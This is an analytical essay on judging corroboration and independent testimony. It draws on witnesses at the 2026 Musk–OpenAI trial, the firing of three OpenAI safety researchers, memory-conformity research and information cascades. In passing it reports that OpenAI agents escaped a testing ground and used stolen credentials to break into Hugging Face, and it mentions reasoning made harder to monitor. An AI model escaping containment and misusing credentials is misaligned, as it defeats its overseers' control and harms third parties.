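Both the directors and their sources were witnesses at Musk's trial in May 2026. The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors at the start that they could believe part of what a witness said and disregard the rest. That is the right way to approach the claim by Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that five witnesses had called Altman a liar.

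Information about the events of 2023 passed mainly from Murati to Sutskever, and from both of them to Toner and McCauley. Toner called Sutskever's approach to the board a starting point for the decision to fire Altman (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Musk was outside this group. He had left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and for some time afterward got news of the company from Shivon Zilis, who advised both him and OpenAI. She testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him after she joined the board in 2020.

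On GPT-4 Turbo, Murati is the only one of the five who could testify firsthand that Altman told her the lawyers had cleared the model. Sutskever got his version from her, so it adds no evidence to hers. Toner testified to a separate statement, that Altman told the board the model needed no safety review. Her belief that this statement was wrong may still have come from Murati, whose material she had received in the memo. Kwon could have told the directors what his opinion had really been, and on that point his account would have been better evidence than all three of theirs.

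Jurors also heard about the episode from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert. He said a board could not accept such conduct, but he was assuming for the sake of the question that Molo would prove the facts (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He was judging how serious the conduct would be, so his testimony is not evidence that it took place.

The evidence is better for the claim that Altman told different people different things. Murati testified to this from her own dealings with him, and Sutskever had the episode with Pachocki, so there are two witnesses to separate events. Murati had also put complaints to Altman in writing on 30 September 2022, more than a year before his removal, so the 2023 crisis can't have coloured them. In that document, which Field describes, she asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she would not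 hear them from others. But most of the document is about chaotic management, and she testified that her concerns were "completely management related", so "liar" is much stronger than most of what she described. She also wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

Toner and McCauley are most useful on what the board was and wasn't told. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that she found out about ChatGPT's release in 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reports that she first learned of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. The news did not come from Altman in either version. Zilis,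 who was not among Molo's five, testified that the entire board had objected to the lack of communication. McCauley said more generally that the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them.

The ceiling on shared evidence doesn't apply to these directors' claim that nobody told them about the release, because each knows this first-hand, not from a document or an informant that could be wrong. It does apply to the inference that Altman wanted to escape oversight, because all the directors draw it partly from the same silence. If the silence had an innocent explanation, such as nobody at the company expecting the release to matter much, they would all be wrong together. Toner had other grounds as well. In a 2024 podcast she said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch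 on Twitter*. Ownership leaves legal records, so an investigator could check at least who owned the fund without relying on her.

When the directors described the mood among the staff, they were passing on what others had told them. McCauley testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which people copied Altman's dishonesty. Toner said that senior executives had expressed serious concerns. Those executives included Sutskever and Murati, so jurors who treated the directors' and executives' testimony on this point as separate evidence were counting some of the same complaints twice. The Mendocino Voice reported that the board was "hearing about" the culture, but The Ringer left this out and quoted McCauley as saying that Altman had presided over a toxic culture.

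Musk's main claim was about a different period. He said that Altman and Brockman had taken his donations for a nonprofit and then turned it into a business. Of the five, only Musk and Sutskever took part in the founders' 2017 talks about the company's structure, and Sutskever did not take Musk's side, testifying that his push for a controlling stake "just felt aggressive to me". Musk is therefore the only one among the five who supports his grievance, and he can add nothing first-hand about what Altman told executives and directors in 2023.

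So none of these claims was witnessed first-hand by all five people. Molo could answer that he was making the broader point that Altman is willing to deceive the people he works with. Separate episodes can support that point even if each has only one witness, just as several unrelated customers with one complaint each can show that a shop cheats. Murati and Sutskever each describe an episode of their own, the two directors describe experiences they largely shared, and Musk, a competitor, has a grievance from years earlier. That is closer to three independent accounts than to five. The case is still substantial, and it would hold up without every story Sutskever got from Murati for the memo.

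### OpenAI's count

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, used the same method to argue the opposite. She told jurors that "every other important witness in the case corroborates" Altman, that all the documents supported him too, and that nobody corroborated Musk, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

Eddy's statement is plainly wrong about Altman's honesty with his colleagues, because Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley were important and did not support him on it. Nor did every document support him, since Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written the memo. The statement is much better supported on the founding of OpenAI and Musk's wish to control it, which most of the lawsuit was about. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all described Musk's demands for control from having been in the talks, not from reading somebody else's memo.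 However, Altman and Brockman were defendants, and Sutskever still has a financial interest in OpenAI.

Zilis is the most valuable witness for Eddy's version. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she would probably help him if she could. Yet she conceded that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. In a September 2017 email to one of Musk's own associates, she wrote that Brockman and Sutskever were holding firm against giving Musk or anyone else control. That email is better evidence than a recollection nine years later. It is also stronger evidence than her concession, because Altman or Brockman could have made Musk a promise without her knowledge.

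Some witnesses relied on the same documents or testimony they appeared to confirm. When lawyers showed Zilis a text she had sent Musk about a deal with Microsoft, she replied that it was "not in my neurons" but that she could see it on the page. A witness who confirms a document this way adds no evidence to it. She also said she now recalled some messages that she had not recalled at her deposition, having reviewed the documents many times since. Those memories may be accurate, but they can't serve as a check on the documents that revived them. Altman supported his claim that OpenAI had created one of the world's largest charities by citing what its chairman, Bret Taylor, had just told the same jury.

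Eddy also goes too far in claiming that nobody corroborated Musk. The Mendocino Voice reported Brockman's testimony that he, Altman and Sutskever rejected Musk's terms and then told him they would accept the existing nonprofit structure. That supports the part of Musk's story in which his co-founders told him the nonprofit would continue. It does not show that they promised to keep that structure permanently, and Zilis's testimony about the documents suggests that Musk later knew of the for-profit subsidiary and was "supportive in spirit".

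Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes Judge Gonzalez Rogers as saying during the trial that the case, like many others, came down to whom the jurors would believe. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jurors didn't have to decide that, because Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. So the verdict is not a finding that Altman was truthful or that the witnesses against him were wrong.

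### The case for second-hand reports

Second-hand accounts still have some value. Sutskever told Eddy that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he did not renounce the memo. When she asked whether relying on second-hand knowledge had been a mistake, he said that such knowledge can be very useful and is an invitation to investigate further.

Some evidence from ordinary companies supports his view. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch summarised their study of more than 2 million internal hotline reports by employees of over 1,000 listed US firms between 2004 and 2017. Managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate a second-hand report than a first-hand one. Firms with more second-hand reports also had fewer lawsuits and government fines.

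Stubben and Welch don't dispute that stories get worse in the retelling, but their explanation is that different people file first-hand and second-hand reports. Employees may well report a minor wrong done to them, such as a colleague moving their stapler, but hardly anyone reports a minor wrong done to someone else. People who saw serious wrongdoing may also keep quiet because they took part in it. A second-hand report has therefore passed through a filter, since someone with little to gain thought the story worth repeating.

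It is less clear how far this applies to AI labs, because the two kinds of report in the study differ in subject as well as in source. Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019) notes that second-hand reports were more often about accounting or business integrity, which may be easier to prove than a quarrel between two colleagues. The size of the effect is also uncertain. An abstract of *Harvard Business Review*'s *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025), which also covers 2 million reports from the same years, describes second-hand reports as "nearly twice as likely" to be substantiated, well above 47.7%.

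The biggest problem is that "substantiated" means that managers accepted the report. Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024), in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, followed up the hotline data with experiments. These suggest that managers suspect first-hand reporters of acting in their own interest and assume that people pass on others' concerns only when they are legitimate. If so, these beliefs could explain part of the gap even if the two kinds of report were equally accurate. The lower number of lawsuits and fines is some evidence that second-hand reports have value, though firms where employees feel free to report may be better run in other ways.

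Even if the filter works as Stubben and Welch suggest, it makes a single report more credible without making several reports independent. If three employees separately repeat a colleague's story because they find it plausible, all three reports still depend on that colleague's word. The filter also works only if the person passing on the story considers whether it is credible. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year and believed Murati without checking, so he was probably a weaker filter than a hotline caller with no stake in the outcome.

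Sutskever's memo was more useful as a list of people to ask. He suggested that the directors talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he named Peter Welinder as a witness. Diane Yoon, who had been at meetings between Murati and Altman, was someone to ask about a human resources question. Sutskever did not speak to Yoon, Kwon or Lightcap about the allegations, and he knew of nobody on the board who had spoken to Welinder. He didn't know whether the directors had followed up his other suggestions. Any of these people might have contradicted Murati or become a second source for something she alone had reported. The directors did talk to Murati. This brought them closer to the origin of the stories, but they still had only one informant. Sutskever said that the process had been rushed.

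## Accounts by people who have talked to each other

The directors who removed Altman in 2023 relied heavily on one informant. The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, each knew first-hand how their own dismissal went, but they talked to each other before they told the public.

The dispute grew out of a security incident in July 2026. Scripps News reported that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI then gave two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access to investigate. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the inquiry, and METR published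 its report in late August. On 1 September a news site, The Information, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", to catch misbehaviour. A 2025 paper led by Balesni and Korbak, with Wang among the co-authors, had urged companies to keep this reasoning visible.

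### The order of events

Within weeks of the article, OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. *The Wall Street Journal* described the investigation later in October, in a report that Hindustan Times also ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI suspected the three of passing model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood. Some of them had set their messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. In September, security staff called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. A week later, OpenAI called them into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

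The *Journal* broke the story on 1 October. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in The Free Press Journal, gives the same date for the dismissals. On 5 October, Nolan wrote that none of the three had commented publicly. On 8 October, the three researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, and each posted a separate account on X. OpenAI replied on X the next day.

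Because the meetings took place at the same hour, none of the three could have heard what OpenAI told the others. In a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced in full, Korbak wrote that he learned of his colleagues' dismissals only after a guard had taken his badge and walked him out. There were therefore three separate observations that afternoon. By 8 October, the three had spent about a week able to compare them and had written a letter together.

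### What OpenAI told each of them

Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of the way he communicated with METR. He added that OpenAI gave no details or other reasons and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that he heard in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. In his post, which KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* quotes, the word "implying" separates what Balesni heard from his interpretation of it.

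OpenAI gave Wang a quite different reason, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. Her phone's mail app showed the executive's inbox mixed in with her own, and she opened a sensitive email by mistake. She says she told the executive immediately.

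Each of these first-hand accounts has only one witness. The three do not confirm one another, since Wang was not on Balesni's call and Balesni was not in Korbak's meeting. However, the differences between them are reassuring. Wang's reason has nothing to do with outside safety groups, which would be unlikely if the three had used their discussions that week to agree on a story about punishment for talking to such groups. Korbak's and Balesni's reasons are more alike, so there is more reason to worry that one of them influenced the other's wording.

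Three people who had broken three different rules would have heard three different reasons, so the differences alone don't show that OpenAI was making excuses, though Wang wrote that the reasons were "simply not adding up".

Korbak's account became more specific over time. He later told the *Journal* that OpenAI had objected to his contact with a third party "through unsanctioned channels", and both he and Balesni said that OpenAI leaders cited their disappearing messages as a reason. If OpenAI objected to the app and not to anything he wrote on it, this is consistent with his earlier complaint that he heard no details. But his post of 8 October did not include this detail.

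The best support for this account comes from OpenAI, because agreement between two opposed parties is stronger evidence than agreement among three allies. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the sole reason for the firings. She had no motive to help Korbak and Balesni, and her remark implies that Signal was at least part of the reason. She also said that OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access, which fits Wang's claim that the company had granted it.

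### The explanation they share

In his post, Balesni wrote that OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". Korbak believed OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang told those still at OpenAI that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

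The three are inferring what other people were thinking. None of them has claimed to have been present when OpenAI made the decision. They reason from much the same premises: their record of advocacy, the timing, and the thin explanations they received. They had also discussed the matter with each other before any of them published a view.

Some invented numbers show roughly how much the three statements should move a reader. Suppose that a researcher whom OpenAI fired for safety advocacy would say so publicly 90% of the time, and that one whom it fired for breaking rules would say the same 60% of the time, out of sincere belief or to protect his reputation. One such statement multiplies the odds that the reason was safety advocacy by 1.5, which raises a reader's probability from 50% to 60%. Three independent statements would raise it to 77%. If the second and third researchers each had a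 50% chance of adopting the first one's explanation, the figure would be 68%. A 90% chance may be more realistic for people who drafted a letter together, and the figure would then be 61%, barely higher than with one statement. Even 77% is low for three witnesses, because people who lose their jobs often dispute the reason.

The three know more about whether the stated reasons were fair. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal against less readable models, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says she reported her own mistake. The claims are about different conduct, so they support each other in one respect. If all three stated reasons were baseless, it would be harder to believe that OpenAI had merely made a mistake about one employee.

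But a company can fire people for bad reasons other than their concern about safety. OpenAI might have been looking for a leaker, sincerely suspected the wrong people, and treated disappearing messages as proof. Balesni suggests something like this in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, where he says part of him wishes it were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". A reader could believe everything the three say about their own conduct and still not know why OpenAI fired them.

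Their earlier public statements are useful because they predate the dismissals. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, collects several. Balesni had written that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. These posts confirm that the three were open critics, so OpenAI could have had the motive they allege. They also show that OpenAI had tolerated the criticism until then. Wang had signed a petition for slower AI development along with 1,385 others, so signing alone can't explain why OpenAI picked her out. The three could correctly reply that they were far more active than most signers.

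In the joint letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much more limited access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November, so the first fear has not come true. The second is harder to dismiss. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that these are short pilots without access to the company's Slack, although Altman had pledged access like an employee's. He quotes criticism from all three researchers and tells readers they need not read it all, since the statements mostly say the same things. The number of people making the claim about access hardly matters, because OpenAI published the terms and anyone can compare them with the pledge.

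### What a joint letter can vouch for

People who sign a joint letter may not all have first-hand knowledge of every claim in it. Many sentences in this letter are about only one signer. The three wrote that Balesni "checked in with his reporting line" throughout and removed sensitive details before he shared anything. Balesni knows whether he did, but Korbak and Wang can confirm it only as far as they saw him do it. Otherwise, their signatures show that they trust him.

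Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three wrote that they were not the source for The Information's article. Each can speak only to their own conduct, so the denials don't corroborate each other as three accounts of the same event would. The joint denial is true only if all three individual denials are true. If a reader were 90% sure of each, and they were independent, the reader should be only 73% sure that none of the three was the source.

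The claim that the firings frightened other staff is second-hand. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues had said they were now scared of talking to outsiders and of raising safety concerns. The three worked in the same part of the company and may well be hearing from the same people. Nobody has said how many of these people there are.

| Claim | Who could know first-hand | Accounts so far |
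|---|---|---|
| OpenAI told Korbak it objected to how he communicated with METR | Korbak and those who met him | One |
| OpenAI told Balesni he spoke too much to outside groups | Balesni and those on the call | One |
| OpenAI told Wang it was firing her over an executive's email | Wang and those who met her | One |
| The use of Signal counted against Korbak and Balesni | Both men and OpenAI's leaders | Two from separate meetings, and a partial admission by OpenAI |
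| None of the three was the source for The Information | Each for himself or herself, and the reporters | One for each person |
| OpenAI fired them for putting safety first | Those who made the decision | None first-hand, and one shared inference |
| The three broke rules on sensitive information | The three and OpenAI's investigators | One investigation, which the three dispute |

### OpenAI's statements

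OpenAI's version reached the public in at least six forms: a statement to the *Journal* on 1 October, an internal memo dated 7 October, the post on X, replies to NPR and to *Fortune*, and the spokeswoman's later remarks to the *Journal*. Everything in them about whether the three broke the rules rests on one internal investigation, and OpenAI has not published the details. A reader who came across all six could easily overestimate the evidence against the three.

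The memo is the weakest of the six as evidence of misconduct. An unnamed research leader wrote it in response to the letter from the three, and OpenAI gave part of it to the press. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, which draws on Agence France-Presse, notes that this extract does not mention the alleged misconduct. The leader did write that OpenAI does not fire employees for raising concerns. That statement is first-hand evidence about at least one person's motive if the leader helped decide on the dismissals; otherwise, the leader was passing on the company's position.

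The post of 9 October came from OpenAI's "research leaders". If they all relied on the investigators' findings, they are like jurors who have seen the same evidence, and having more than one of them adds little to the post's credibility.

OpenAI's language grew stronger over the nine days. On 1 October it said that the three had mishandled sensitive information. By 9 October it was describing a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told *Fortune* about a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. None of these statements includes a date, a document or a recipient, so they show that OpenAI stands by its conclusion but give no one else a reason to accept it.

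OpenAI's statements also differ in places. It first accused the three of violating policies on "accessing and handling" information, but its spokeswoman later said that Wang's access was not a problem. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the firings to the contact with METR. But OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of it. As with the three researchers' accounts, the differences may arise because several people described a complicated matter in a few words.

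One investigation can still outweigh the accounts of three witnesses. OpenAI's investigators looked at the phones, and they could presumably check who had opened which emails and when. If they found a confidential document in a message to an outsider, that would be stronger evidence than any number of sincere denials. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. A company might say that whether it had strong evidence or little, so readers can't infer much from its silence on the details.

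Twenty House Democrats asked Altman for those details in a letter dated 29 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence, and requested answers by 13 November. Records of what the three sent would be new evidence, but another summary of the investigation's conclusions would be a seventh version of the same account.

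### Greenblatt's denial

Greenblatt is the only person outside OpenAI who would know what he learned from the three. Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named him as the suspected leaker. He denies it, and told the *Journal* he never shares confidential information with reporters.

He is a first-hand witness to his own conduct, but also a party to the dispute. He had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid less readable designs, the same cause that Balesni was promoting inside OpenAI. He had publicly urged an investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and METR had contracted him to help with it and has since hired him. An admission would damage his career and his friends' case. He would very probably deny the leak whether or not he was responsible, so his denial barely changes the odds that he was. METR and Redwood said only that they take confidentiality seriously, which describes their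 policies.

His denial is also narrower than some readers may think. In the words the *Journal* quotes, he denies passing confidential information to reporters but does not say whether he received any. The Italian site Punto Informatico, in its version of the *Journal*'s story, reports that he also denied receiving any. If he did deny it, he would be a second witness to what Korbak and Balesni sent him, though hardly an independent one. Even if he was not the leaker, OpenAI's complaint could still be well founded, because someone can break a company's rules on sensitive information without any of it reaching a newspaper.

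### What conversation does to honest memory

The three may have influenced each other's opinions. Conversation can also change what honest people remember, an effect psychologists call memory conformity. A witness may assume that the other person had a better view, or go along with them to avoid an awkward disagreement. Like the bank witness who came to remember the mole, she may also forget that she only heard about a detail.

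In *Memory Conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed 60 students and 60 older adults a video of a girl entering an empty university office to return a book. Participants saw one of two versions, filmed from different angles. Only one version showed the book's title, and only the other showed the girl taking a £10 note from a wallet. Some participants then discussed the video in pairs, believing that they had both watched the same one, before each took a memory test alone. Of those who had talked, 71% reported at least one detail that they could only have got from their partner, compared with none of the control group, who had no discussion. Among those who had not seen the theft but had talked to someone who had, 60% said that the girl was guilty. Older and younger adults were about equally susceptible.

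The borrowed details in this experiment were mostly true. The girl did take the money, so a participant who said so after talking to her partner was wrong only about having seen it. A police officer who interviewed both participants would correctly conclude that the girl took the money, but would think two people had seen the theft when only one had.

In *Following the Crowd*, Edelson, Sharot and colleagues (2011) examined whether such changes last. Participants watched a film in small groups and took memory tests alone over the following days. The researchers then showed them false answers that supposedly came from the other viewers. On questions they had earlier answered correctly and with confidence, participants switched to the group's wrong answer about 68% of the time. Later the researchers told them that the answers had been random and tested them again. About 41% of the errors remained.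 So some participants had only been going along with the group, while others had come to remember the film differently. Asking a witness to set aside what a colleague told her may therefore not work, even if she tries to.

People seem to influence each other's accounts more when they are close. Hope and colleagues (2008), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, found that people adopted more from the account of a friend or romantic partner than from a stranger's. The three researchers were colleagues and had written a paper together the year before.

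Gabbert's participants thought they had seen the same video, so it was reasonable for them to fill gaps in their memory from their partner's. But Korbak, Balesni and Wang knew they had been in different meetings, and none of them had reason to think a colleague knew better what OpenAI had told him or her. People also tend to remember the gist of being fired, if not the exact words. Memory conformity is a bigger risk for what the three lived through together, such as how the rules on outside contact had worked in practice over the summer. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". After a week of discussing those norms, they may sincerely remember them as clearer and more permissive than each would have said on the first day. OpenAI's managers also had to talk to each other before they issued a statement, and their memories could have drifted in the opposite direction.

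### When talking helps

Discussion can also improve an account. Vredeveldt, Hildebrandt and van Koppen (2016), in *Acknowledge, Repeat, Rephrase, Elaborate*, interviewed people who had seen a play, some in pairs and some separately. Those interviewed together made fewer errors than separate witnesses whose answers the researchers pooled, because partners corrected each other. Pairs who took up and built on each other's remarks also remembered more than pairs who did not.

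However, *Collective Memory* (Weldon and Bellinger, 1997) found that a group working together recalls less than the same number of people working alone whose answers are then combined. Group members interrupt each other's trains of thought. A group still remembers more than any one member does, so whether talking helps depends on the comparison.

The value of an account that several people have checked together also depends on what the reader wants. Such an account may be best for a reader who needs accurate details, such as the dates on which Korbak spoke to METR, but it no longer shows how many people independently confirm a claim. The plane crash example has the same trade-off, since the expert who had read her colleague's report was more accurate but added less to it.

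The dismissals show another benefit of witnesses talking to each other. The three had to compare notes to learn that OpenAI had called them all in at the same hour and given them different reasons. A rule that witnesses must never talk would have protected their memories, but it would also have hidden a pattern that the public, and perhaps a court, would want to know about.

### Weighing a joint statement

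A record that someone made before talking to the others is the best protection against conformity, because later conversation can't change it. For the exit meetings, a note that Korbak wrote that same afternoon, or a message he sent a friend before he knew about his colleagues, would be stronger evidence than his post a week later. Other records should also exist. Wang says she asked IT twice to remove her access to the inbox. Balesni says he had authorisation to talk to Greenblatt, and that he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, either of whom could confirm it. If these records confirm what Wang and Balesni say, whom they talked to in October will no longer matter.

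Details that only one signer could know also add weight to a statement, particularly if the other side could easily refute them. One example is Wang's description of two inboxes merging on her phone. Neither of her colleagues could have supplied it from experience, and OpenAI's IT staff could check most of it. By contrast, the joint letter and Korbak's post both use the word "pretext", and Balesni called the firings "pretextual". People who have drafted a text together are likely to share wording like this, so a reader should count fewer separate accounts on the question of motive.

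Disagreements are a good sign if the signers don't edit them out. A joint letter tends to remove them, since everybody has to accept every line. The separate posts of 8 October kept Wang's different reason and Korbak's own theory about monitoring, and a few weeks later Balesni still said that it might all have been a badly run investigation. Those posts and later remarks are more useful than the letter for counting accounts.

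## Open letters and the number of signatures

Three people signed the joint letter of October 2026, and each knew part of the story from experience. On 20 November 2023, three days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's employees signed a letter demanding his return. Someone who signs a letter may know that its statements are true, or she may sign only because she wants what it demands or has seen her colleagues sign.

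### What OpenAI's staff signed

About 500 employees, including several executives, signed the letter at the outset, and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747 of 770 (97%) by the end of the day.

The full text of the OpenAI employees' letter appears in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*. The signers said they would leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new independent directors, and Altman and Greg Brockman returned. Their two main claims about events were that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests, and that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company be destroyed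 "would be consistent with the mission". By the signers' own description, the "leadership team" dealt with the board. So a few executives could vouch for these claims, and several hundred other people were taking their word for it.

The signers did not claim in the letter that Altman had been honest with the board, and most of them had no way of knowing whether he had. OpenAI has still used the number of signatures to defend him. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* covers a 2024 interview in which Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, accused him of lying. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. At the Musk trial in 2026, where Altman's honesty was a central issue, OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the vast majority of the company had signed, The Standard reported.

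The letter is excellent evidence that the staff publicly backed Altman's return. It is much weaker evidence about his honesty, though staff who thought he lied habitually might have been slower to demand him back. Even *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview*, which is sceptical of many of her claims, treats the staff's support as only modest evidence that the board was wrong.

Ilya Sutskever, who had written the memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, was one of the signers. He did not retract anything in the memo by signing. Ortutay and O'Brien reported his testimony that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

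A single first-hand statement about Altman's honesty is more useful than a signature. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. Geoffrey Irving, who worked for Altman for two years, wrote that Altman was always nice to him but lied to him on various occasions. The two accounts are compatible because each man described his own experience.

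### Money and pressure

Many employees had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged the deal almost certain to fail without Altman. A typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years, according to Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft*.

Employees risked far less by signing the letter than by leaving OpenAI. Microsoft had promised jobs to all who wanted them, and the head of Salesforce had offered to match researchers' salaries, but Microsoft's promise was only verbal and one employee doubted that it would make up for lost equity. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) recounts that a former employee later called the threat to leave "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Other insiders maintained that staff were ready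 to go, though to start-ups and not to Microsoft.

Sohail adds that some employees felt pressured to sign. Sohail and DailyAI both rely on a single Business Insider report with unnamed sources, so together they add no evidence beyond that report. The clearest first-hand account comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not signed "despite pressure to do so", but did not say who had pressed him or how. He also said that, shortly before his firing, a lawyer asked whether his team was loyal and what he had been doing during the board crisis.

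Toner said that employees heard early on, wrongly, that the only options were Altman's immediate return and the end of the company. In her account, some then supported his return because of the share sale, and others because they loved their team, cared about their work or didn't want to lose their jobs. She added that people with bad experiences of Altman kept quiet for fear of retaliation. She was reporting other people's feelings, and she had an interest in explaining away a letter that demanded her resignation. In his reply, Taylor neither confirmed nor denied that staff had been afraid. None of these accounts shows how many of the 747 signed under pressure.

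By Monday night 23 people had not signed, though some of them may have been away. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* names four who appear to have refused: Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems. All four had left within six months. Transformer reports a dismissal only for Aschenbrenner, and Leike and Kokotajlo said they had lost confidence in how OpenAI was handling safety, so the departures may not indicate retaliation. Because the article is about people who left, it would have missed anyone who refused to sign and stayed.

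### How hundreds can follow two

Even when no one is paid or pressured to sign, hundreds of signatures can contain the information of only two people. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In an information cascade, people sensibly ignore their own information because the choices of those before them are stronger evidence.

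Suppose employees decide one at a time whether to sign, and that signing is the right choice if the board made a mistake. Before anyone has evidence, the chance that it did is 50%. Each employee has a private signal, such as her own experience of Altman, which points to the right choice 70% of the time. She can see who signed or refused before her, but not why. If the evidence balances exactly, she follows her own signal. The table shows what happens if the first two both sign.

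| Employee | Odds of a mistake, before her own signal | If her signal favours signing | If her signal favours refusing | What her choice reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 1 | Signs | Refuses | Her signal |
| Second | 2.3 to 1 | Signs | Refuses, because of the tie | Her signal |
| Third | 5.4 to 1 | Signs | Signs | Nothing |
| All later ones | 5.4 to 1 | Signs | Signs | Nothing |

The first signature multiplies the odds that the board made a mistake by 0.7 divided by 0.3, or about 2.33. The second does the same, because an employee with the opposite signal would have refused, and the odds rise to about 5.4 to 1. If the third employee's signal favours refusing, the odds fall only to 2.33 to 1, so she still signs. Because she signs whatever her signal is, the fourth employee learns nothing from her signature. The fourth and all later employees are therefore in the same position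 as the third. However long the list becomes, its effective number of accounts is 2, and the probability that the board made a mistake stays at 84%.

If the first two employees disagree, their choices cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. A cascade will still have begun by the tenth person about 99% of the time. If the first matching pair are both mistaken, which happens 16% of the time, the cascade leads everyone after them to the wrong choice. By contrast, the majority of 101 people who each decided alone would almost never be wrong.

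The strength of the evidence also depends on how people break ties. In the 1992 article, a person whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. Because the second signature might come from a coin toss, the whole list supports odds of only about 3 to 1.

A cascade can also break easily, because it rests on only a few people's signals. Suppose the fiftieth employee sat in on the board's discussions, and her colleagues know her signal is right 90% of the time. If it favours refusing, it outweighs the 5.4 to 1 odds and she refuses. The odds are then close enough to even that the next employee will follow her own signal, so signatures carry information again until a new cascade forms.

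### Where the staff letter departs from the model

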